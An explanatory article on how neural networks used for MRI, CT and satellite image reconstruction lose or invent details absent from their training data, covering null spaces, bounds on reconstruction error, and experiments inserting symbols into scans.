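# How neural networks reconstruct image details that were absent from their training data

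## Reconstructing an image from incomplete measurements

Many imaging instruments take measurements from which a computer works out an image that would account for them, a step called image reconstruction. An MRI scanner measures radio signals from the body, and a CT scanner measures how much of each X-ray beam gets through. Over roughly the past decade, engineers have handed much of the reconstruction to neural networks, which learn from example images how to suppress noise and make up for missing measurements. This helps because an MRI scan with fewer measurements is shorter, and a CT scan with fewer or weaker X-rays exposes the patient to less radiation. Microscopists and users of satellite images apply networks in much the same way, often to sharpen a picture beyond what the optics resolved.

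Reconstruction is harder when an image differs from the training examples. The network may correctly reconstruct an unfamiliar detail, meaning a small feature of a kind that no training image contained. It may also omit the detail, replace it with a familiar structure, or distort what lies beside it. The result depends largely on whether the instrument captured the detail.

### The forward operator and its null space

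The usual model of a measurement is

y = Ax + e

where x is the list of pixel values in the true image, y is the list of measurements and e is noise. The forward operator A is the map from an image to its measurements, and the inverse problem is the task of recovering x from y. For MRI and CT, A is to a good approximation linear: the noiseless measurements of two images added together are the sum of their separate measurements.

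In MRI each measurement is a Fourier coefficient, which gives the strength and position of one pattern of stripes with a particular spacing and direction. Any image is a sum of such patterns. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 of them, and collecting every coefficient takes time, so a fast scan skips most. The acceleration factor is how many times fewer measurements the scan takes than a full one. At a factor of four the scanner collects 16,384 coefficients, which leaves 16,384 equations for 65,536 unknowns. (Real scanners listen through several receiver coils at once, which complicates A and narrows the gap somewhat.)

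A CT measurement, after a logarithm, is the total absorption along one X-ray beam's path through the body. The traditional reconstruction method, filtered back projection, filters these totals and smears them back across the image. It works well with many angles and little noise, but less well with fewer angles.

With fewer equations than unknowns, different images can produce the same noiseless measurements. The null space of A is the set of all changes to an image that leave those measurements unchanged. In accelerated MRI, it contains every pattern built only from the skipped stripes. In CT, it contains every pattern that sums to zero along each measured line. For example, adding 1 to the top-left and bottom-right pixels of a two-by-two image and subtracting 1 from the other two leaves every row and column sum unchanged. If those sums are the only measurements, this chequerboard pattern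 lies in the null space. Measuring the diagonal sums too would reveal it, because one rises by 2 and the other falls by 2.

In *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020) describe the contents of the null space as "invisible" to the imaging system, then extend the concept to account for noise. Any linear A splits an image into separate patterns and multiplies each by its own gain (its singular value) to produce the measurements. To recover a pattern, a computer divides by its gain, which magnifies the noise along with the signal. With a gain of 0.01, noise of size 0.1 in the measurement becomes an error of 10 in the image. Bhadra and colleagues therefore set a threshold and assign every pattern with a gain at or below it to a generalised null space. Each image then splits in exactly one way into a part that the measurements can determine stably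 and a part that requires additional information.

### Filling in what the measurements leave open

Add a null-space pattern to an image that fits the measurements, and the result fits just as well. Something other than the data has to choose between them. Auras, Gandikota and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Exploration of Variational and Machine Learning Approaches to Inverse Problems*, review the main ways of choosing. The classical one looks for the image that minimises a sum of two terms, in the simplest case

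‖Ax − y‖² + λR(x)

The first term grows as the simulated measurements Ax move further from the real ones. The second term, the regulariser, grows as the image moves further from what the designer expects images to look like. The number λ sets the relative weight of the two terms. R(x) can also be read as the negative logarithm of the image's probability before any measurement, which is why the literature calls an assumption about what images look like a prior.

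Sparse regularisation takes R to be the total size of the image's coefficients in a fixed representation such as wavelets, which build an image out of localised ripples at several scales. It assumes that a few large coefficients capture nearly all of the image. Setting the skipped Fourier coefficients of an MRI scan to zero produces ghosts and streaks in the image. If the scanner skipped coefficients irregularly, these artefacts spread over many small wavelet coefficients. A standard algorithm then alternates between adjusting the image to fit y more closely and shrinking every wavelet coefficient by a fixed amount, which sets the small ones to zero. Over many rounds, it fills in the skipped Fourier coefficients with values that make the whole image simple in wavelet terms, without using any example images.

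Regularisers of this kind have good mathematical guarantees, but Auras and colleagues point out that they are too crude to describe realistic images faithfully. A learned reconstruction replaces the hand-written assumption with one fitted to examples. Researchers collect high-quality images x, obtain or simulate the matching incomplete measurements y, and adjust the network's parameters until its outputs are close to x on average. If closeness is measured by squared error, the ideal output for a given y is the average of all the images that could have produced y, each weighted by how probable the training examples make it. The network therefore fills the null space with whatever the training images usually had there. For a patient who resembles the training set, this is often a much better guess than wavelets can supply, but training does not penalise bad guesses about images unlike any in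 the set.

Designs differ mainly in where A enters the computation:

- A direct network produces the image in a single pass. A common choice is the U-Net, which shrinks an image through successive layers to gather context and then enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. It often starts from a rough reconstruction and cleans it up, and A need play no further part.
- An unrolled network runs a fixed number of rounds of an iterative algorithm like the one above, with small trained networks in place of steps such as the shrinking. Each round typically compares the current image with y by way of A.
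- A diffusion model learns from images how to turn random noise into a plausible picture in many small denoising steps. When it serves as a prior, the reconstruction method interleaves those steps with corrections that pull the picture towards agreement with y.

Auras and colleagues report that unrolled networks tend to need less training data than fully learned ones, but that running them for more rounds than they had in training typically causes severe artefacts. A diffusion model trained once can serve many scanner settings, because A is used only during reconstruction, but separate runs can produce different images from the same y. Some direct networks confine the learned correction to the null space of A, so that it cannot alter anything the instrument measured. In all these methods, comparing the reconstruction with y protects only the details that y contains.

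### Two pixels

In a toy example, each image has two pixels, and in every training image the two are equal, with values such as (1,1), (4,4) and (7.5,7.5) over a wide range of brightness. The true image is (5,1), so the unfamiliar detail is the contrast between its pixels.

Suppose the instrument measures both pixels, each with a little noise, so that y is close to (5,1). In training, the two readings were always noisy measurements of the same number, so the network learned to average them, which was the best policy. If the noise in each reading has variance σ², the raw readings have an expected total squared error of 2σ², and averaging cuts this to σ². For the true image here, however, averaging returns roughly (3,3), and the expected squared error is 8 + σ². The network therefore does worse than the raw readings unless σ² exceeds 8, at which point the noise would hide most of the contrast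 between the pixels.

The mistake shows up in the residual, which is the difference between the real measurements and the simulated measurements of the output. Here the residual is (5,1) − (3,3) = (2,−2). If the noise is typically about 0.1, a residual of 2 is too large to be noise, and a computer can detect it without the true image.

Now suppose the instrument measures only the sum of the two pixels. The reading is 6, and the null space consists of all multiples of (1,−1). A network trained on images with equal pixels returns (3,3) again. The simulated measurement of this output is 6, so the residual is zero and the output is a consistent reconstruction, meaning that it agrees with the real measurements to within the noise. But (5,1), (6,0) and (0,6) are equally consistent, because their pixels also sum to 6.

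The two cases produce the same wrong image for different reasons. When the instrument measured both pixels, it recorded the contrast and the network discarded it, so better software could recover it from the same data. When the instrument measured only the sum, it never recorded the contrast, and software can recover it only through a prior that happens to favour the right answer. Mathematicians have used this limit to derive lower bounds on the error of any method. For the same reason, checking the residual can reveal the loss of a recorded detail but not the loss of an unrecorded one.

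Real details are often measured, but only weakly. An instrument might measure the sum of two pixels and one hundredth of their difference. For the image (5,1), the second reading would be 0.04, too small to distinguish from noise of 0.1. Although the instrument records the difference in principle, in practice that detail belongs to the generalised null space.

Other methods can also lose the contrast between the same two pixels. Sparse regularisation can add a penalty of λ for each unit of difference between neighbours. With both pixels measured, and half the squared misfit as the data term, it returns (5 − λ, 1 + λ) until λ reaches 2, and (3,3) from there on. A modest λ of 0.1 therefore preserves most of the contrast, giving (4.9,1.1). With only the sum measured, any positive λ gives (3,3). A generative model, which is trained to produce new images like its examples, might be able to output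 only pictures of the form (z,z). Its best fit to the readings (5,1) minimises (5 − z)² + (1 − z)², which gives z = 3. A search within a generator's range cannot accurately reconstruct an image outside it, which Auras and colleagues count as a major limitation. A diffusion model that had learned the equal-pixel rule strictly would return (3,3) on every run for a sum of 6, and the agreement between runs would reflect only the training set.

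### Erased details, invented details and hallucination

An erased detail is a feature of the true image that is missing from the reconstruction, such as the contrast in (5,1). In diagnosis, this is a false negative. An invented detail, or false positive, is a realistic feature of the reconstruction that the true image lacks. For example, suppose the two-pixel network is trained on images whose first pixel is always five times as bright as the second. Given only the sum of the two pixels in a true image (3,3), it returns (5,1), again with a residual of zero. Both errors can occur in the same place, as when a network replaces a small lesion with a stretch of ordinary blood vessel.

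Papers in this field often call such errors hallucinations, but definitions vary. Bhadra and colleagues use the word for false structures that the prior introduced and that the measurements could not have produced. This excludes artefacts with other causes, such as an inaccurate model of the scanner. Some authors count erased details as well as invented ones, which can change a reported hallucination rate considerably. Readers therefore need to check the definition before comparing rates.

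In image reconstruction, "hallucination" began as the name of a technique. Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade, at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to enlarge the tiny faces in surveillance footage. *Identity-Preserving Pose-Robust Face Hallucination Through Face Subspace Prior* (2021) dates the term "face hallucination" to 2000, but Baker and Kanade's 1999 technical report, *Hallucinating Faces*, already describes the added pixels as "in effect, hallucinated".

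The conference version of *Hallucinating Faces* (Baker and Kanade, 2000) explains the procedure. For each pixel of the large image, the algorithm finds the training face whose coarse features at that spot most resemble those of the small input, and copies that face's fine changes in brightness. It then solves for the image that best fits both the copied changes and the input. One experiment enlarged faces from 24 by 32 pixels to 96 by 128, which meant estimating sixteen unknown pixels for every known one. With about 5,000 training samples, the method almost never did worse than a standard smooth interpolation that uses no knowledge of faces.

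Baker and Kanade also tested their method on pictures without faces. On random images, its results differed little from interpolation, and on 50 miscellaneous pictures, mostly outdoor scenes, its error was larger than interpolation's. This is an early measurement of how a learned prior performs outside the class it was trained on, although error figures don't show what the wrong pixels looked like. They acknowledge that the new detail did not come from the enlargement itself, which added no information.

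Two years later, Baker and Kanade (2002), in *Limits on Super-Resolution and How to Break Them*, explained why such a method is desirable. As the magnification grows, the requirement that the large image reproduce the small one provides less and less useful information, and a prior that only favours smoothness produces a blurred image. They proposed an algorithm that recognises local features and sharpens each accordingly, which they called a "hallucination algorithm".

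Later work on enlarging images applied the word "hallucination" to the output instead, using it for fine texture in the large image that the small one does not contain. The null space of a tomographic scanner has a more complicated structure, and Bhadra and colleagues warn that hallucinations in tomographic images may not be limited to fine texture.

### Unfamiliar details and adversarial perturbations

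Much of the criticism of learned reconstruction concerns adversarial perturbations, which are changes to the measurements, too small for a person to notice, that someone has computed to mislead a particular network. Bhadra and colleagues treat this instability as a separate concern from novel abnormalities that even a large training set may lack. Unlike a perturbation, an unfamiliar detail can be large and plainly visible in the true image, and nobody designed it to mislead the network.

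A method can pass one test and fail the other. The averaging network is stable, because changing its two readings by a small amount changes its output by no more than that amount. But it erases any contrast, however large. For the instrument that records one hundredth of the difference, a method that multiplies that reading by 100 recovers (5,1) exactly when there is no noise. But a perturbation of 0.02 in the faint reading shifts the reconstructed contrast from 4 to 6.

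## What mathematics proves about lost and invented details

Some errors follow from the measurements alone, whatever software computes the image. Suppose that (3,3) and (5,1) are both possible images and that the instrument measures only the sum of the pixels. Both images give a reading of 6, so a method that returns one image per reading must return the same image for both. The two are √8, or about 2.83, apart, so any such method is off by at least half that distance, about 1.41, on at least one of them. Returning the midpoint, (4,2), limits the error to about 1.41 for either image. The network trained on equal pixels returns (3,3), which is exactly right for the first image and off by about 2.83 for the second.

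Mathematicians have used this observation to prove that a method which reconstructs some images better than the measurements justify must either produce false details elsewhere or be sensitive to noise. They have also derived bounds on how large the false details can be.

### Worst-case kernel size

*On the existence of optimal multi-valued decoders and their accuracy bounds* (2023), by Nina Gottschling and co-authors, extends the two-pixel calculation to inverse problems in general. The feasible set of a measurement y contains every image judged possible that agrees with y to within the noise, and its diameter is the largest distance between two of its members. The worst-case kernel size ("kernel" is another word for the null space) is the largest diameter that any measurement can produce. It is therefore the greatest distance between two possible images that could give the same measurement,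 each with its own permitted noise.

No method can have a worst-case error below half the worst-case kernel size. For the pair above, the kernel size is 2.83, so the bound is 1.41, and reconstructing (4,2) achieves it. Noise enlarges the feasible sets. For example, if the reading of the sum can be off by up to 0.5, a reading of 6.4 could come from either (3,3) or (3.4,3.4).

A worst-case bound does not depend on how rare the bad pair is. *Average Kernel Sizes* (2025) shows that the best achievable average error on a data set lies between half the average kernel size and the full average kernel size. However, the average error can be low even when a rare detail is lost. Suppose that 99 of every 100 images with a sum of 6 are (3,3) and one is (5,1). Always returning (3,3) gives an average error of 0.028, compared with 1.41 for always returning (4,2). Training to minimise the average squared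 error gives (3.02,2.98), which erases nearly all of the rare image's contrast.

### Accuracy on one image can transfer its detail to another

*The troublesome kernel*, by Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, examines what happens when a method does better on particular images than the null space should allow. The first version, from January 2020, concentrated on instability, and its examples included a CT network that washed out a bird and a logo. The version published in *SIAM Review* in 2025 treats false details separately, because even a perfectly stable method can produce them.

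Stability here means a small Lipschitz constant L, which is the largest factor by which a reconstruction method can magnify a change in the measurements. The first theorem concerns a true image x and a detail d whose measurements are small, with ‖Ad‖ ≤ δ. If a method with Lipschitz constant at most L reconstructs x + d from the measurements of x + d to within δ, then it also reconstructs x + d from the measurements of x alone, with an error of at most (1 + 2L)δ, for any noise of size at most δ.

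The proof starts from the fact that the noisy measurements of x differ from those of x + d by at most 2δ, with one δ from the noise and one from the detail. The method can magnify that difference to at most 2Lδ, and its original error on x + d adds another δ.

The theorem is informative only when the detail is much larger than (1 + 2L)δ. For the instrument that records the sum of two pixels and one hundredth of their difference, the image (3,3) gives the readings (6,0) and the image (5,1) gives (6,0.04). The detail that separates them, (2,−2), has size 2.83 in the image but only 0.04 in the measurements. Suppose a method has L = 10 and reconstructs (5,1) to within 0.04. Given the readings of (3,3), it must return an image within 21 × 0.04 = 0.84 of (5,1), so it invents most of the contrast between the two pixels.

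Gottschling and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training a network to reconstruct a brain image from simulated measurements of a fivefold accelerated MRI scan. They had pasted a thumb and a Mickey Mouse figure into the image, and only the figure lay in the null space. When the network reconstructed the same brain from measurements of an image that lacked both details, it added the figure but not the thumb. A second network, for CT from 50 angles, learned to recover an image containing the word "SIAM" and inserted the word when reconstructing the same image without it. These cases were staged, since the researchers chose the details that the networks inserted to be nearly invisible to the scanner, but they confirm the theorem's dividing line between details with small measurements and details with large ones.

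There is plenty of room for such details, since the null space of a 256 by 256 MRI image has 49,152 dimensions at fourfold acceleration. The second part of the theorem is that every family of networks contains one that transfers the detail in this way. This has no bearing on how often ordinary training leads to transfer, because the proof uses a network that nobody would train or use. The proof sets the weights of the last layer to zero and its constant term to x + d, so the network returns x + d whatever the measurements are.

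### Accuracy on two images requires instability

A method with a large Lipschitz constant can avoid the limit set by the first theorem. The exact inverse for the faint-difference instrument reconstructs both (3,3) and (5,1) perfectly, and its Lipschitz constant is about 71. Another theorem shows that any method that reconstructs both equally well must be about as unstable.

It concerns two images x and x′ whose measurements differ by at most η, and a continuous method that reconstructs both to within η. Near the measurements of x, changes of size η or less can then move the output by a factor of at least

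(‖x − x′‖ − 2η) / η.

With η = 0.04 in the two-pixel case, the factor is (2.83 − 0.08)/0.04, or about 69. The same small changes also cause false details, because adding A(x′ − x) to the measurements of x turns them into the measurements of x′, and the method then returns x′. Gottschling and colleagues also prove that a method is unstable in the same way if its performance is inconsistent, meaning that it reconstructs x accurately but turns the measurements of x′ into a third image far from x.

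Training sets can easily contain such pairs. If two training images have nearly equal measurements, pushing the training error towards zero raises the Lipschitz constant. This is the accuracy-stability trade-off in the paper's subtitle, and it is one reason to train with added noise.

It is harder to prove whether ordinary noise would ever produce a damaging change. Gottschling and colleagues show that each damaging change they construct is surrounded by a ball of others that also cause damage, so noise whose probability density is positive everywhere has a nonzero probability of causing a false detail. They describe such events as "not rare", but their proof allows the probability to be arbitrarily small. They can raise it close to 1 by choosing Gaussian noise with a tiny spread, centred on a damaging change, but real scanner noise has no reason to be centred there. They acknowledge that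 the result gives no control over the noise's variance. A further theorem, for scans that record a subset of Fourier or similar coefficients, lets the variance shrink as the number of measurements grows, but the probability approaches 1 only if the noise's average stays close to a damaging change.

Gottschling and colleagues also showed that noise centred on zero could make an MRI network replace a real feature with a false dark area. In the 2020 version, they explain that they generated 100 samples of noise and chose by eye the one with the largest artefact, then repeated this with 20 samples and with one. Random noise can evidently cause this error in that network, but a search for the worst case does not estimate how often it happens.

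### Good results on the training set do not settle the matter

Gottschling and colleagues prove that small errors on a training set, even a large and varied one, do not guarantee that a network will be safe on similar images. Their result applies to any finite training set T, any method with Lipschitz constant L and error at most δ on every image in T, and any detail whose measurements have size at most δ/(4L). For every such combination, they construct infinitely many sets of possible images that include T and on which the method gets the detail wrong. If images from T turn up with probability at most q, then with probability at least 1 − q the method's output is within 2δ of the true image with the detail wrongly added or removed.

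The additional possible images are copies of one training image, each with the detail added. The detail is multiplied by a different complex phase in each copy, since MRI images are complex-valued. The copies' measurements are almost the same as the original's, so the method returns the original without the detail. Gottschling and colleagues call this a hallucination, though it would usually be called an erased detail. The probability 1 − q can be close to 1 because they filled the set with such copies, not because any hospital's scans look like that.

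They add that this differs from overfitting, in which a network does well on its training images and badly on test images. The conclusion would hold even if T also included the test images. A network can therefore get excellent test results and still lose a detail that no test image contained.

The theorem also shows that, for each of these constructed sets, some algorithm reconstructs every image to within δ, because it is designed using information about which additional images the set contains. However, the algorithm relies on a tiny difference between exact, noiseless measurements, so noise of similar size would make it fail. In practice, the extra information about possible images has to be supplied, because a small training error cannot replace it.

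Gottschling and colleagues prove a related theorem about the best possible method, meaning the one with the smallest worst-case error. They construct sets of images for which any sufficiently stable method with small training error has a larger worst-case error than the best possible method. The two-pixel case has the same structure as their proof. If (3,3) is in the training set and (5,1) is possible but absent, a method with zero training error must output (3,3), but the answer with the smallest worst-case error is (4,2). If both are in the training set, no method can fit both, because they produce the same reading and a method gives only one answer per reading.

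Sparse regularisation can avoid these results if A satisfies a condition called the robust null space property. Roughly, the condition requires that no pattern in or near the null space be concentrated in a few coefficients of the chosen representation. Two nearly sparse images with nearly equal measurements must then be nearly equal themselves, so there is no large detail to transfer. This protects only nearly sparse images, and only on scanners that satisfy the condition. If only the sum is measured, no such condition can distinguish (3,3) from (5,1). Gottschling and colleagues also note experiments by others in which sparse methods were vulnerable to worst-case noise and distribution shift, and they decline to recommend one kind of method over the other.

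### Detail transfer in consistent methods

In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) study methods whose output always agrees with the measurements. They replace the linear operator A with any continuous forward map f, assume that the noise is always smaller than a known ε, and let a method return several images for one measurement, as a diffusion model does. They define the distance from this set of images to a given image as the distance from the given image to the farthest member of the set.

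Their definition of a hallucination is detail transfer. A method transfers the detail d onto the true image x, at size η and for a chosen set of noise vectors, under three conditions:

- The false image x + d is itself one of the possible images.
- For every noise vector in the set, the output lies within η of x + d and at least η away from x.
- For at least one of those noise vectors, the output includes x + d exactly.

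The detail can be a subtraction, so the definition covers erased details as well as invented ones. The number η is a threshold, not the size of the detail. If the true image is (5,1) and the network returns (3,3) from the sum, the detail is (−2,2), with size 2.83, and the conditions hold for every η above 0 and up to 2.83. A wide range of valid thresholds indicates a clear case of transfer. Iagaru and colleagues tested an MRI network, using a scan with a pasted anomaly as the true image. They found that the valid thresholds ranged from 1.33 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.25 × 10⁻³, measured as the average difference per pixel over the region of the anomaly. When they used the scan without the anomaly as the true image and the scan with it as the supposed false one, no threshold satisfied the definition, as expected for a network that never produced the anomaly.

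From this definition they prove that a consistent method can transfer only details that are almost invisible in the measurements:

‖f(x + d) − f(x)‖ ≤ 2ε.

The noisy measurements lie within ε of f(x), because the noise is smaller than ε. They also lie within ε of f(x + d), because the method returned x + d and its output is consistent. So f(x) and f(x + d) are at most 2ε apart. For the faint-difference instrument with noise below 0.1, the limit is 0.2 and the contrast registers as 0.04, so transfer is possible. If the instrument instead measures both pixels, with the same noise, the contrast registers as 2.83, which is above the limit, so no consistent method can erase it.

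Iagaru and colleagues say that no method can distinguish two images whose measurements are this close. This is true for some noise but not all. If the noiseless measurements are 1.9ε apart, a reading near the midpoint fits both images, but a reading close to f(x), on the side away from the other image's measurements, fits only x. Two images can be confused once their measurements are within the bound, and usually are once the measurements are much closer.

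They tested this on eightfold accelerated brain scans by taking a detail from one scan, keeping only its null-space part and blending the result into another scan. Blood vessels and a pineal cyst added this way still looked realistic, and a standard U-Net left them out of its reconstructions. A mass looked very different after the same process, because the scanner records a substantial part of it. A consistent method could not have invented that mass from the other scan's measurements. A scan can therefore largely miss an abnormality that is obvious in the full image, and which abnormalities it misses depends on the scan pattern.

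Their next theorem gives necessary and sufficient conditions. It assumes a consistent method that returns only possible images and a threshold no larger than half the size of the detail. The method transfers d onto x exactly when it is too accurate on the false image x + d, meaning that on the readings in question, every output lies within η of x + d and at least one output equals it. The equivalence uses the fact that a reading that is f(x) plus some noise is also f(x + d) plus some other noise. An output within half the detail's size of the false image must be at least half the detail's size from the true one.

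This is useful because a researcher does not need to know the true image. They can take an image that the method reconstructs accurately, remove or add a detail, and check whether the altered image is possible and fits the same readings. If so, the method would get the altered image wrong.

### Half the diameter of the feasible set

When a consistent method returns only possible images, its output and the true image both belong to the feasible set. Its error therefore cannot exceed the diameter of that set, and its error overall cannot exceed the worst-case kernel size. Iagaru and colleagues then prove that some detail transfer is inevitable.

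Suppose the feasible set of a reading has diameter D, and let η be any threshold below D/2. A method that returns only possible images will transfer some detail at size η if it is very stable, so that every reading within the noise of this one leads to outputs within η of a single image. It will also do so if it is consistent and concentrated, meaning that the images it returns for this reading all lie within η of one another. A method that returns a single image is always concentrated.

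Suppose the method returns an image z and the feasible set has diameter D. The set cannot fit inside a ball around z with a radius smaller than D/2, so for any η below D/2, some feasible image x lies more than η from z. If x is the true image, the method has transferred the detail z − x. Iagaru and colleagues call this the inevitable transfer of small details, but "small" refers to the threshold η, and the detail itself can be larger. In the two-pixel case, D/2 is 1.41 while the transferred contrast has size 2.83.

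The two-pixel case shows two ways to avoid this problem. A method can return (4,2), which is not on the list of possible images, and be off by 1.41 whichever image is true. Or it can return both (3,3) and (5,1), in which case its output is not concentrated. A clinician might well prefer the pair because it reveals the ambiguity, but an error measure based on the farthest returned image assigns the pair an error of 2.83 whichever image is true.

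The theorem also complicates the advice to make networks more stable. Instability is one cause of false details, but a very stable method transfers them too. Iagaru and colleagues make this point about training with added noise.

They tested two networks to see how close real networks come to the bound. In 2,000 brain scans, they used the same null-space pasting to replace the central ventricle, a fluid-filled cavity, with one from another scan. Of the resulting pairs, 1,686 passed checks that the measurements were close enough and the reconstructions consistent. The network's larger error on each pair was usually more than half the distance between the two images, but of the same order of magnitude. It sometimes exceeded the full distance, because two images poorly represent the whole feasible set.

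The other network was a diffusion model that sharpens images from the Sentinel-2 satellites fourfold. For patches of 16 by 16 pixels, its errors were close to the lower bound. Iagaru and colleagues infer that it returned something near the centre of each feasible set and avoided sharp detail, much like a method that returns (4,2).

### Realistic appearance and uncertainty

The midpoint has the smallest worst-case error but looks like neither of the possible images. In a real scan, the equivalent is a blur. In *Looks Too Good To Be True*, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) study generative restoration models, which are designed to produce sharp images that viewers cannot tell from real ones, rather than this kind of compromise. They use "hallucination" only for invented details. They define the inherent uncertainty of a restoration problem in information-theoretic terms and prove that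 the lowest uncertainty any such model can achieve rises with the realism of its output. For perfectly realistic output, it is at least twice the inherent uncertainty.

A calculation with squared error illustrates the idea, although the theorem concerns a different quantity. Suppose that the images (3,3) and (5,1) are equally likely when the sum is 6. Returning (4,2) always gives a squared error of 2. To look perfectly realistic, a method must return each of the two images half the time. If it chooses at random, its squared error is 0 half the time and 8 the other half, so the average is 4, twice the error of returning (4,2).

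Even a model that had learned the probabilities perfectly would show the doubling, so poor training is not the cause. Cohen and colleagues therefore identify a cause of invented details that is separate from unfamiliarity and that a larger training set would not remove. Realism still has value, since a blurred image can hide a difference that several sharp alternatives would show.

### How far the proofs reach

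All the bounds on feasible sets depend on which images count as possible. For a sum of 6, the list changes the verdict on a network that returns (3,3):

| Possible images with sum 6 | Diameter of the feasible set | Smallest achievable worst-case error | Worst-case error of returning (3,3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3,3) only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (3,3) and (5,1) | 2.83 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| Every image with no negative pixel | 8.49 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

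The same output is perfect in the first row, twice as bad as necessary in the second and the best available in the third. This dependence is awkward for unfamiliar details, because the bounds take account of a rare tumour only if somebody has already put images with such tumours on the list.

Using a finite data set as the list underestimates the ambiguity. Iagaru and colleagues searched more than 16,500 brain slices for two whose eightfold accelerated measurements differed by no more than plausible noise, and found none. Judged by the data set alone, such scans would never be ambiguous, so they had to paste in details by hand. Similarly, in their experiment with withheld digits, the kernel size without noise was zero because no two digits in the collection had identical low-resolution versions. The estimate also depends on how distance is measured. An error confined to a small region nearly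 vanishes when averaged over a whole image, so they measured distances within a region of interest, which someone also has to choose.

None of the theorems gives a failure rate for a scanner in use. The half-diameter bound guarantees that some image in the feasible set would be reconstructed incorrectly, but that image might occur in half of all patients or in one in a million.

The proofs also do not explain failures in which a network discards details that the instrument recorded. For example, the averaging network erases the contrast in (5,1) even when the instrument measures both pixels. With noise below 0.1, that contrast is about 14 times the limit for consistent methods, but the limit does not apply to this network because its output is not consistent. The theorems in *The troublesome kernel* do not apply either, because they concern images with nearly equal measurements, and the measurements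 of (3,3) and (5,1) are very different here. Only experiments can establish how often trained networks discard details that a real instrument recorded.

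## Experiments that insert a detail absent from training

In the simplest such experiment, a researcher takes an image, draws on it something that appeared in no training image, simulates the measurements of the altered image, and checks whether the drawing still appears in the reconstruction. Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019) did this with playing-card symbols and the letters "CAN U SEE IT" in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*. The paper, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2020, claimed that deep learning typically produces unstable reconstruction methods, which two other groups soon disputed.

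All the networks in that dispute are now at least five years old, so the results are a poor guide to current products. But researchers still use the basic experimental design. Iagaru and colleagues used a more anatomical version in 2026, testing brain scans with pasted cysts and blood vessels.

### Card symbols and letters

Antun and colleagues tested six networks, published in 2017 and 2018, with different designs, training images and sampling rates. The symbols and letters represented details such as a small tumour, clearly visible in the true image but covering little of it. As a control, they ran sparse regularisation, which uses no training images, on the same measurements. If this method recovers a symbol that a network loses, the measurements contained enough information to recover it and the network discarded some of that information. They therefore attributed the losses to the networks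 rather than to the inverse problem.

A symbol should also affect the measurements if it is uniformly brighter than its background. In CT, it cannot lie in the scanner's null space, because it raises the total along every measured beam that crosses it. In MRI, it raises the image's average brightness, which is a Fourier coefficient that scans normally collect. The measurements capture its exact outline less reliably, since sharp edges depend on fine stripes that a fast scan mostly skips.

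| Network | Training images | Measurements used | Inserted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ell 50 | 475 synthetic images of ellipses | 50 CT views out of 1,000 | Lost completely |
| DAGAN | 15,912 brain MRI images | 20% of Fourier coefficients | Substantially blurred |
| MRI-VN | 200 knee MRI images from 10 patients | 15% of coefficients, 15 coils | Moderately degraded |
| Deep MRI | 30 frames from each of 5 heart scans | 25% of coefficients (33% in training) | Preserved |
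| AUTOMAP | 50,000 brain MRI images from 131 people | 60% of coefficients | Preserved (a heart symbol) |

The preprint shows these results as pictures, without an error figure for each symbol, so "blurred" and "moderate" are judgements by eye.

Ell 50 is a U-Net that cleans up a filtered back projection. With only 50 views, that image is full of streaks, which the network learned to estimate and subtract. Every training image consisted of ellipses, so removing anything that did not belong to an ellipse worked well in training. The network presumably removed the letters along with the streaks.

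DAGAN is also a U-Net that cleans up a rough image. During training, a second network tried to distinguish DAGAN's outputs from real scans, which pushed DAGAN towards realistic results. DAGAN left traces of the symbols, but Antun and colleagues still considered the blurring critical. MRI-VN is an unrolled network with ten rounds. Antun and colleagues noted that it reconstructed details poorly in general, so its trouble with the letters may have little to do with their unfamiliarity.

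Deep MRI is the important exception. It preserved the inserted details even though its training images showed hearts and contained no text or symbols, and the test gave it fewer measurements than it had in training. AUTOMAP, trained only on brain images, also reconstructed a heart symbol that the researchers added to a brain image.

### Restoring the measured coefficients

Deep MRI's design explains much of its success. It alternates five small networks with five correction steps. After each small network cleans up the image, the correction step computes the image's Fourier coefficients and, wherever the scanner measured a coefficient, substitutes the measured value. This restores anything the small network erased from those coefficients.

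In the two-pixel example, the correction turns an output of (3,3) back into (5,1) if the instrument measured both pixels, but changes nothing if it measured only their sum. Deep MRI's output likewise matches the measurements exactly, so with noiseless measurements all its errors lie in the null space. A large, bright symbol lies mostly outside the null space.

MRI-VN also compares the image with the measurements in each round, but it only nudges the image towards them, by an amount learned in training. Ell 50 and DAGAN do not return to the measurements after forming the rough image. The order of the results fits this difference in design, except for AUTOMAP, which kept the symbol even though it maps measurements straight to an image with no correction step. However, it had an easier task, with 60% of the coefficients of a small image (128 by 128 pixels), and it was trained on far more images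 than the others.

The networks differ in so many ways that the test cannot isolate the cause of a loss. Testing Med 50, another of the six networks, could have helped. It has the same architecture as Ell 50, the same 50 views and the same number of training images, but those images are CT scans from the Mayo Clinic instead of ellipses. If Med 50 had kept the letters, the likely cause of Ell 50's loss would have been its narrow training set. If Med 50 had also lost them, the architecture or the small number of views would have been a more likely cause. The preprint reports Med 50's sensitivity to perturbations but gives no inserted-detail result for it.

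### Sensitivity to tiny perturbations

Deep MRI did badly on a different test, in which Antun and colleagues searched for small changes to the true image that would alter a network's output as much as possible. Their algorithm starts from a faint random pattern and repeatedly makes the adjustment it calculates would change the output most, with a penalty that keeps the pattern small. For Deep MRI, they stopped the search after 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 steps. The changes were almost invisible in the image, but the reconstructions ranged from slightly wrong to nearly unrecognisable. They considered the mildest case the most worrying, because a clinician would find it hard to recognise the artefact as a technical fault.

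Deep MRI's final correction step explains this combination of strengths and weaknesses. It copies the measured coefficients exactly, so a tiny change in the measurements changes that part of the output by the same tiny amount. The large artefacts must therefore lie in the coefficients that the scanner skipped, which the small networks fill in.

The two weaknesses can also combine. AUTOMAP reconstructed the heart symbol well from clean measurements, but the symbol faded and then disappeared as the researchers strengthened a perturbation designed for that network. They reported that networks that did very well on one test tended to do very badly on the other, although MRI-VN had trouble with both.

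A further test gave the networks more measurements than they had in training. Deep MRI improved, MRI-VN levelled off, and Ell 50, Med 50 and DAGAN got worse, Ell 50 most steeply. Extra CT views remove streaks from the rough image that Ell 50 receives. Its results presumably got worse because it had learned to correct one particular pattern of errors, and the cleaner input no longer looked like its training data.

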